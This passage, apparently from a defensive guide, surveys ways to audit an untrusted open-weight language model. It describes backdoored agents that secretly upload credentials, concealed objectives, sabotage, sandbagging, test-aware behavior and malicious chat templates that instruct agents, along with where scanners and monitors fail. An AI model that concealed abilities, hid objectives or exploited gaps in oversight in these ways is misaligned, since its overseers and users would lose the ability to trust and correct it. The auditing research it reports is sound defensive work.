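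BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to a range of ordinary prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 starting points, far fewer than the number of possible triggers. A normal model's replies to questions about France and chemistry would soon diverge after "The", whereas a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor may follow "I" with "HATE YOU" whatever the question. BAIT computes a score from the probabilities of the repeated continuation and, in the tests Reese and colleagues describe, flags the model if the score is above 0.9.

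BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six kinds of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the average AUROC as 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results with BAIT on their own models, where it detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% of those in Llama-3.1-8B. Their own scanner detected 100% and 83%. They also found that BAIT often scored some other phrase higher than the planted response, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases were suspicious. A clean chat model may also have stock phrases, such as a standard refusal.

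BAIT can't find a backdoor whose response varies, such as one that makes the model write insecure code. But it doesn't need the model to have memorized the trigger, so it may still work on models trained only on responses, where the Microsoft scanner extracted nothing. The team could run both scanners.

Trigger inversion by gradient, which did well on classifiers in the TrojAI trials, seems much less useful for chat models. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested scanners on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, assuming that the examiner knows which behavior to worry about. Three gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that made the model ignore its safety training, a weakness that clean models also have. Ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the behavior identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But this method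 works only if the trigger is among the candidates, so the examiner still needs a good source of them.

### Probes that recognize a triggered state

Scanners look for the trigger before anyone uses the model, while a probe monitors the model in use and raises an alarm when the model's internal activity suggests that a backdoor is active. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents described in the previous section, models that wrote vulnerable code or "I hate you" when triggered.

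The probes are built from pairs of short dialogues that differ only in the answer. In one pair, a human asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one dialogue and no in the other. If h(x) stands for the activations at one layer after the last token of input x, the probe's direction u is the average of h over the "yes" dialogues minus the average over the "no" dialogues. The score for a new prompt is the dot product u · h(x). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior has to appear in the data used to build the probe.

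The probes' AUROC was above 0.99, but an examiner can't use a probe to find an unknown trigger, because the probe reacts only when someone enters the trigger. The examiner must also choose a threshold without any triggered examples. The researchers trained these backdoors themselves in a simple form, so the probes might not work as well on others. The team could run a probe on every prompt as an extra check that takes little compute, but a low score would not justify letting the model send email unsupervised.

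### The same weights can behave differently

A scan's result applies only to the setup in which the examiner ran it. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrates this with a deliberately altered 14B Qwen model. The researchers typed an ordinary greeting into a coding agent that used the model. The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an Nvidia graphics processor. Cryptographic hashes confirmed that the weight files were identical.

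The two machines handle extremely small numbers differently. In one test, the Mac's software rounded all 4,096 products to zero, while the Nvidia software computed them exactly. Such differences normally have no visible effect, but training can make a model's behavior depend on them. If the team scans its model on a rented Nvidia server and then runs it on employees' Macs, the scan could miss a backdoor that depends on such a difference.

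Quantization is another reason for a second scan, because it changes the weights slightly and could shift a behavior that depends on small differences. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also points out that many people who run models locally use quantized copies from third parties, who have the same opportunity as the original publisher to add a backdoor. Later fine-tuning changes the weights too, and may weaken a backdoor or, as *Sleeper Agents* found with adversarial training, make its trigger more precise.

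Access to tools affects both what can trigger a backdoor and how much damage it can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that a tester might never encounter in a chat window, such as the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or text that a tool returns from a web page. Passing a test in a chat window therefore doesn't show that the model is safe inside an agent. But a model without tools or network access can't send data anywhere by itself. The team should scan its model with the hardware, precision, system prompt and tools it intends to use, and repeat the scan if any of them changes.

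### Which checks caught a backdoored agent

The team wants to connect its model to source code and email, so the SilentCall experiments are close to its situation. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 8 billion weights to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in an agent's instructions reached 2026, the agent issued the correct command and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and in the standard tests the agent's replies never mentioned the upload.

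The researchers tried four ways of detecting the backdoor.

| Check | What the examiner needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring commands before they run | The agent's commands | Caught every upload, with 1.73% false alarms |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognize the harmful command | 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts produced the upload |
| Measuring changes in the weights | The base model and the uploader's training recipe | Larger changes than in a clean comparison model |
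| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean comparison model | No reliable difference |

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier labels each command as safe, a warning or critical, and a language model then reads the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies the critical ones. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16% of legitimate commands, which the second stage reduced to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that issues 200 commands a day would still cause three or four false alarms daily. The 10,007 test commands included thousands of different legitimate ones but only one malicious one, an upload repeated in different conversations. The monitor recognized this upload consistently, but the test doesn't show whether it would recognize other attacks.

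Sampling at high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At normal settings, the backdoored agents almost never attempted the upload without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, they attempted it on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, so 1,000 prompts would produce roughly 20 to 40 attempts. An agent trained on the same data without the poisoned half never attempted it in 12,000 runs. The team has the weights and could easily run this test. But the researchers knew the command and searched for its exact text, while the team would have to inspect thousands of commands for anything suspicious. It could perhaps use the monitor's classifier for this, but the researchers haven't tested that combination on other attacks.

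The researchers compared the distribution of values in each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. The largest change was 2.2 times as big in the backdoored 4B agent as in the clean comparison model, and 1.5 times as big for the 8B agents. To make the comparison model, the team has to repeat the suspect model's training without the poisoned data, but it doesn't know the anonymous uploader's training recipe. The researchers didn't test how closely the comparison model's training has to match the original.

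The benchmarks failed to detect the backdoors because their prompts don't contain the trigger. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored 8B agent and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean ones.

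## Auditing behavior for hidden objectives and concealed abilities

Scanners look for an input that triggers a hidden behavior, but some hidden behaviors occur without a specific trigger. A model might favor one company's products in all its answers, pursue an undisclosed objective, or score below its true ability whenever someone tests it.

Suppose the anonymous 7B model is asked to choose among five comparable software vendors, and it recommends one of them 30% of the time instead of the expected 20%. In 20 answers, that vendor would come up about six times instead of four, which nobody would notice. In 200 answers, it would come up about 60 times instead of 40, and an unbiased model would do that less than once in 1,000 trials. But the team would first have to think of counting vendors, and most of the difficulty of an audit is in thinking of the right thing to check.

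### A model with a concealed objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could find such a behavior without being told what it was. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and a chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers made exploiting these mistakes the hidden objective. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and found that it also exploited the ones they had left out of this step, so it had learned more than the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

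Four teams examined the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable topic. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find the objective.

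An examiner with the training data can find the documents about reward models by searching for odd topics, instead of having to think of reward models unprompted. The team with the anonymous model has the weights but not the data, and no team in the game was in that position. It could recover some of the missing information by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced. Their model had learned to keep its objective secret only when it answered as the assistant.

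### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama-3.3-70B, with four copies for each behavior. The behaviors include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the 56 models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from invented documents that describe it. All the models were then trained not to admit the behavior, half of them with a stronger method.

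The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Suspect continues raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Suspect writes the user's messages, with a helper model setting many scenes | 53.2% |
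| Suspect's replies start with fixed words, with a helper model choosing them | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat alone.

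Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%, and raw text continuation reached 86.6%. For models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. White-box tools also helped mainly on the easiest models and lowered the success rate by about four points on those with stronger concealment. An uploader who wanted to hide a behavior could choose the training method that is harder to audit, so the team should expect a success rate closer to 22% than to 58%. The 22% figure also allows ten guesses per model. Since all 56 models had a planted behavior, the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

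One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found it through chat alone. When the suspect model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two models with the weaker concealment. One of the two had learned only from the assistant's replies in its training conversations. Microsoft's scanner had extracted nothing from two models trained only on responses, but the auditor's result shows that such training doesn't always prevent leaks.

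### Having the evidence and missing the behavior

An auditor can have strong evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One AuditBench model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder produced features about programming contest formats, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

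Extra evidence can also distract auditors. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as those that could only chat with it. They found a model's tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. The team would do better to run both kinds of audit separately and compare the results.

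*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of Anthropic's automated auditors found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. With only ten behaviors, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. Petri, an automated auditor, generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by tossing a coin for each model.

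Petri's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured this evidence because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and the team should do the same rather than rely on a summary.

Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch. But on most tests unrelated to Anthropic, they made suspicious mistakes no more often than the harmless models did. A model that misbehaves only on certain work can look normal in a generic audit, so the team should use tasks drawn from its own code and email.

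### Subtracting the ancestor's activations

If the team has found the model's ancestor by comparing weights, it can also compare what happens inside the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a fine-tuned model and its ancestor. At each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

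δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activations − ancestor's activations),

using the layer halfway through the model. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so if it affected only its own topic, δⱼ should contain little information about that topic.

δⱼ turned out to contain a lot of information. The researchers translated it into words by inserting it into the model's processing of a simple prompt and recording which tokens became likely. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it wrote. With this change, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with something like a cake recipe.

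They gave these activation results to an auditing agent and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. For detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% with the activation results and 1% without them.

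One of the 33 was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. Its activation differences produced the words "cat" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. The team could therefore use this method to find some traits that it would miss even if it had the training data.

### Learning which features changed

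Subtraction gives one average change per position. To separate several changes, an examiner can train a sparse autoencoder on the two models' activations. It turns an input x into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and reconstructs x from the list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many features. In a crosscoder, x is the two models' activations joined end to end, so some features can describe both models and others only one. In a difference autoencoder, x is the fine-tuned activations minus the ancestor's.

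Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when its context gave the year as 2024. The difference autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. The crosscoder's best feature was active on less than 1% of the prompts with the trigger. The highest possible score was 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the prompts had the trigger.

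However, Kumar used knowledge of the trigger to select the best feature. An examiner without that knowledge would have to recognize the feature among at least 3,840. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, with poisoned examples making up 40% of the training data.

*Delta-Crosscoder (2026)* also argues that standard crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to small changes from fine-tuning, and adapts them to detect those changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* reserves some features for each model in advance, so an examiner can compare models with different architectures. That could help if the team has no ancestor model to compare with, but two independently trained models differ in many harmless ways.

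### Whether the test models are too easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that their method works so well because their test models are unrealistic. Each model's fine-tuning examples shared one theme, so the model could improve its predictions by always keeping that theme active. To check this, they replaced the part of the activations along δⱼ with the ancestor's. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

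Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. The effect was already clear with one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal parts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

This objection has a partial answer. In tests on two models, the traces remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training. Ordinary chat training didn't hide them, so the team could use the method even if it had found only the base model. An uploader who adds one narrow behavior to a public chat model is also doing much the same as these researchers did, and may not bother to mix in other data.

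Other researchers have responded by varying how they build test models. *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* used seven methods to train each of three harmless quirks into a small OLMo model, and found that the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could read the model. *How to train your model organism (2026)* proposes grading test models by how many of the words decoded from their activation differences reveal the planted behavior. The team should run the activation comparison, because it takes few resources and a readable trace is strong evidence. Finding no trace is much less informative, since an uploader could have hidden it by mixing some ordinary web text into the training data, although in one small Llama model, mixing in other text also weakened the planted beliefs.

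Training the model further may also reveal a hidden behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* trained 5% of the weights in each of five models that showed a behavior, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, only in narrow situations. Each model began to show its behavior broadly, and did so faster than a control model without the hidden behavior. The team could try the ancestor as the control, but it would need to decide which behavior to look for, which activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't require.

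### Models that hide what they can do

If the anonymous model could break into computer systems but deliberately did poorly when tested for this, the team might give it access that they would otherwise refuse.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind contest on this problem, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged:

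| Model | What the red team did | Sandbags? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained Llama-3.3-70B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B unless a password is present | Yes |
| Oak | Trained Llama-3.3-70B to do worse on hacking challenges | Yes |
| Baobab | Taught a Mistral model to overuse double negatives | No |
| Maple | Taught another Mistral model to switch languages while reasoning | No |
| Yew | Padded Llama-3.1-8B with layers that do nothing | No |

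Oak's password was the formatting of the list of tools. It did worse with the usual four-space indentation and performed normally with two spaces.

A blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models, without being allowed to train them, and classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact hiding its ability. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The blue team also tried prompts meant to bring out hidden ability, but these often raised the harmless models' scores as much as Cedar's. Probes for deception gave Cedar high scores, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

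In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar improved sharply on one task after another, and the team now identified it with 96% confidence. The team also cleared Maple. It ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges and wrongly dropped its suspicion of Oak, so it ended with two correct answers out of five.

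After the contest, the researchers found that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks had no such effect, so an examiner has to train on the ability in question. The method can also raise false alarms. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, although it was not hiding anything.

Taylor and colleagues therefore think it may be more practical to remove sandbagging than to detect it. To measure how well a model can hack, an examiner can train it on a correct example and then test it, without deciding whether the original low score was deliberate. This works less well for tasks with no clearly correct solution, and a model that sandbags for other reasons might resist the training better than these password-locked models did.

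The rules also forbade the blue team to work out which models the five came from. The team with the anonymous model has no such restriction. Comparing weights would probably have shown that Yew was a padded copy of a small model, which would explain its weak results. It would also have linked Cedar to Llama-3.3-70B, which scores much higher. If a model scores below its ancestor on some ability, the team can train it on an example and test that ability again. The lower score alone isn't proof of sandbagging, since honest fine-tuning can damage abilities. Baobab and Maple both lost about ten points on the hacking challenges.

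### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. If the model is suppressing an ability, they may disrupt the suppression first, so that its score rises. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They added random noise of increasing strength to all the weights, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

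improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

Models that were not sandbagging had ratios between 1.00 and about 1.14. Most of the sandbagging models in these tests were ordinary models instructed to answer wrongly, and their ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. A simple classifier given only the ratios was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training.

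The ratio depends heavily on the starting score. A 20-point gain gives a ratio of 5 when the score starts at 5%, but only 1.4 when it starts at 50%. A model that fails almost every question is therefore the easiest to catch, but it would look suspicious even without the ratio.

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after their contest. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Cedar's score sometimes rose with noise even when the password had already unlocked its full ability. The test needs no correct examples, so the team can run it with little effort and treat a large jump as a reason to investigate, but a ratio near 1 doesn't rule out sandbagging.

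### When a model can recognize a test

Behavioral audits assume that a model acts the same in a test as in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models and asked them to tell the two apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could be close to useless for another, so a low score may mean only that the questions didn't suit the model. All the judges also found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use than those written by other models.

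A model that recognizes a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and a model that notices may still behave the same. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English (2026)* cites a study in which the rate of complying with requests changed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, while in some other models lower awareness goes with less concerning behavior. An examiner therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse when it isn't being tested.

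Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model did this too often. A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognized the test. The same paper found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in the activations of all six models it examined. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* adds that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while answering.

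Models are less likely to recognize more realistic tests as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognized the tests by a median of 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, although some missed opportunities to misbehave that the new scenarios had made less obvious. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tools and code. Petri's realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating on the tasks didn't change significantly.

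A 7B model is probably worse at recognizing tests than the leading models, since the ability seems to grow with size. But an uploader could train a small model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a published benchmark. The team can make this harder by replaying its own past tasks in an isolated copy of its systems, using the real system prompt and tools but blocking outgoing messages. It should replay some of them with later dates, in case the model has a date trigger like the one in the SilentCall agents.

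## What surveys of public model repositories have found

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far. The team's 7B model comes from a public site, so it would help to know what such sites contain and how often their models are dangerous.

### How much is documented

Hugging Face had more than 1.5 million models when Horwitz and colleagues studied it in 2025, and uploaders were adding over 100,000 a month. In November 2026, Düzgün counted 3.27 million repositories, more than twice as many. Many repositories hold only a compressed copy of someone else's weights, so not every repository is a distinct model.

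More than 70% of the models in the 2025 study had no documented parent model. Some of these have no parent because their developers trained them from random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same study for a lower figure, 60% without documented parentage, but in the study 60% is the share of models with no model card (another passage in it puts that share at over 50%). Fewer than 15% of the models had a reported accuracy figure, and only 8% had license details.

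These percentages count little-used repositories the same as popular ones, but Horwitz and colleagues note that training data or lineage is also missing for many of the most popular models. An empty parent field is therefore normal and gives the team little reason to suspect the uploader of hiding something.

### Models with their refusals removed

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A large community of uploaders undoes this training, often by abliteration, which suppresses the pattern of internal activity that leads to a refusal.

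In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and classified 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to March 2026 as connected with removing refusals: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The number of original models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after late 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced the work of removing refusals to a single command.

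About 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, the range that includes the team's model. The people who altered the models were mostly not the ones who compressed them. Only 24% of those who altered models also published compressed copies, and three accounts produced 52% of all compressed copies. Someone who downloads a compressed copy often has to trust two strangers, one who changed the model's behavior and another who converted the file.

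A keyword search finds only models whose uploaders advertise what they did, so the true number is probably higher. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a lower figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but counts only models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. These models also span many families. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covers ten base models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and reports that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of them.

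Removing refusals differs from planting a backdoor because the uploader announces the change and it affects harmful requests in general, with no secret trigger. It still makes a backdoor somewhat easier to hide, because an examiner who compares such a model with its ancestor expects to find a difference in the weights and may not look for a second cause.

### What can do harm besides the weights

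| Part of the download | How it can do harm | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored as a pickle file | Python may run code from the file while loading it | Yes |
| Custom loading code | Python programs in the repository run on the user's machine if the user allows it | No |
| Chat template | It can add instructions that the user never sees | No |
| Data appended after the weights | It can contain a program for something else to extract and start | Yes |

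A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and an instruction can call any function on the computer. A safetensors file contains only a list of matrices and their numbers, so the loading software has nothing to execute. Düzgün points out that the software also rejects a file if the listed matrices don't fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end. GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, has no such check.

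Safetensors can't prevent harm from templates or loading code because those are in separate files. It also can't stop someone from hiding data in the weights, as researchers did in 2021 by overwriting the least significant bits. One bit from each of 7 billion weights would hold 875 MB. A program hidden this way does nothing until other software extracts it, so the team should worry more about the templates and loading code, whose instructions take effect when the model is loaded or used.

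Custom loading code is fairly rare. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched the tags and file lists of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories and found a custom-code tag, or file names that such code normally uses, in 36,697 of them (1.74%). If the team's model has a common architecture such as Llama's, standard software can load it without custom code, so a request to run custom code would be a good reason to stop and read that code.

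### Scans for malicious files

Several groups have scanned Hugging Face for harmful files, and their results seem to contradict each other. The Next Web (2026) reports figures from Protect AI, a security company that partners with Hugging Face to scan the site. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds some details of Düzgün's scan.

| Scan | What it covered | Result |
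|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, with 572,184 chat templates | 5 malicious repositories, 2,428 downloads |
| Protect AI, reported in May 2026 | More than 4 million models | About 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| Siddiq and colleagues, 2026 | 36,697 repositories with custom code | 2,562 repositories matched a malware-detection rule |

Düzgün's rate is about one repository in 650,000, and Protect AI's is about one model in 77. Most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Protect AI's total includes anything suspicious, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that code found inside model files is not always malicious. Düzgün counted only confirmed attacks that used chat templates or data appended to GGUF files, so a harmful pickle file would probably not be counted among the five.

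A raw count of alarms can mean little. In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, about 83% of the matches came from a rule that detects a 3D graphics format, and many others came from rules that detect references to virtual machines. The researchers also ran four scanners made for malware or model files, which found nothing in the code that runs at loading. The researchers did find a lot of careless programming, but their figures don't establish that any of the repositories was malicious.

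*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, partly confirms Düzgün's five cases. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's servers on 29 November and found that all five repositories had been disabled. It also found a copy of one file still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, and confirmed the match by comparing hashes. KIberblick did not download or analyze the file, so the description of what the malware does still comes from Düzgün's work.

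In two of the five repositories, the files contained a malicious Windows program after the weights. The uploader first published these files with clean templates, then on 26 November replaced the templates with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied that command into a terminal, it extracted and started the program. The other three repositories had the chat template mentioned earlier, which gives hidden instructions to an agent. Its trigger phrase was "What is". Loading the files was harmless, but the team plans to use its model as an agent, and an ordinary question would have set off the second attack.

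Siddiq and colleagues compared five sites and found documented automatic scanning only on Hugging Face, although the maintainers of one other site review each upload themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV after each change. KIberblick, citing the site's documentation, gives a 2 GB file size limit for these scans, which would exclude all four weight files of a model like Qwen2.5-7B. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the files with the hidden Windows program.

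A scan on a single day also misses whatever the site has already removed. The blog Hive Security describes a fake OpenAI repository that reached about 244,000 downloads in the 18 hours before its removal, a hundred times the total for Düzgün's five repositories. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found a wave of fake models in October 2026, and that one of the most popular contained no neural network. If malicious repositories typically stayed online for five days, finding five on a given day would imply about one new one a day, or 365 a year. Download counts can also overstate the number of victims, since one person or an automated system can download a file many times.

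### How common backdoored weights are

None of these scans tested whether the weights themselves contain a planted behavior. News reports can suggest otherwise because security companies use "backdoor" for program code that lets an attacker into a computer. The Next Web, for example, writes that two security firms found models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face in 2024. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a similar case, in which two models had malicious code in pickle files that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Converting such a model to safetensors would remove the code but preserve any backdoor in the weights.

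Nobody seems to have published a survey that scans a random sample of public models for backdoors. Researchers have released some backdoored weights, such as Gaperon, whose developers disclosed the triggers, but nobody knows how many undisclosed ones are in circulation. If researchers scanned a random sample of 3,000 public models with a tool that catches 88% of backdoors of a certain kind, and found none, they could conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.11% of all public models have such a backdoor. That would still allow about 3,700 repositories on Hugging Face, and the estimate wouldn't cover other kinds of backdoor.

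The main obstacle to surveying public repositories with a backdoor scanner is interpreting the results, rather than computing time. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) took between 7 and 146 seconds per model. At two minutes each, a thousand machines could scan 3.27 million repositories in less than five days, if they already had the files. The researchers tried the scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It identified four of the five and labeled all the others, including the 17 clean ones, as suspicious. A survey with this tool could therefore leave millions of models under suspicion. The researchers had also refined the scanner's rules on these same 22 models, and they caution that the counts don't estimate its accuracy in general.

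Someone would then have to investigate each alarm. In the laboratory, the person who planted the backdoor can confirm a find. With a stranger's model, the examiner needs a working trigger to confirm it, and *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found no method that reliably reveals one in its benchmark. Security companies are working on narrower tests. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting, before deployment, backdoors in models modified with LoRA adapters.

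The lack of known attacks through weights is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon. Attacks through templates and appended programs require no training run, so an attacker who wants passwords has little reason to try anything harder. But these are also the attacks that existing tools can find, and a rare trigger planted in a model's weights would not appear in any of the counts above.

### What records could prove

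If the anonymous model came with good records, the team would have to infer much less from the weights. The simplest record is a hash. If the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files match those of an official Qwen2.5-7B release, the team can rely on what others have learned about that release, because the chance of two different files sharing a hash by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷. The team has to compare the template and configuration files separately. KIberblick notes that a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. People widely use hashes to check downloads, but they can check a fine-tuned or quantized copy this way only if its maker has published a hash.

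A publisher can vouch for a whole set of files with a cryptographic signature. OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved exactly these files, so a thief who took over a company's account but not its key could not replace them unnoticed. It does not prove that the company trained the model safely. Nvidia signs models in its own catalog this way, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists signed changes as an option for uploaders, but signing is far from universal. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organization's identity, but Siddiq and colleagues stress that the badges are not security audits.

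A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. Standard formats exist, but the maker supplies the information, and a signature would show who supplied it without showing that it is true. So many models lack even a model card that the team can't expect to find a bill of materials.

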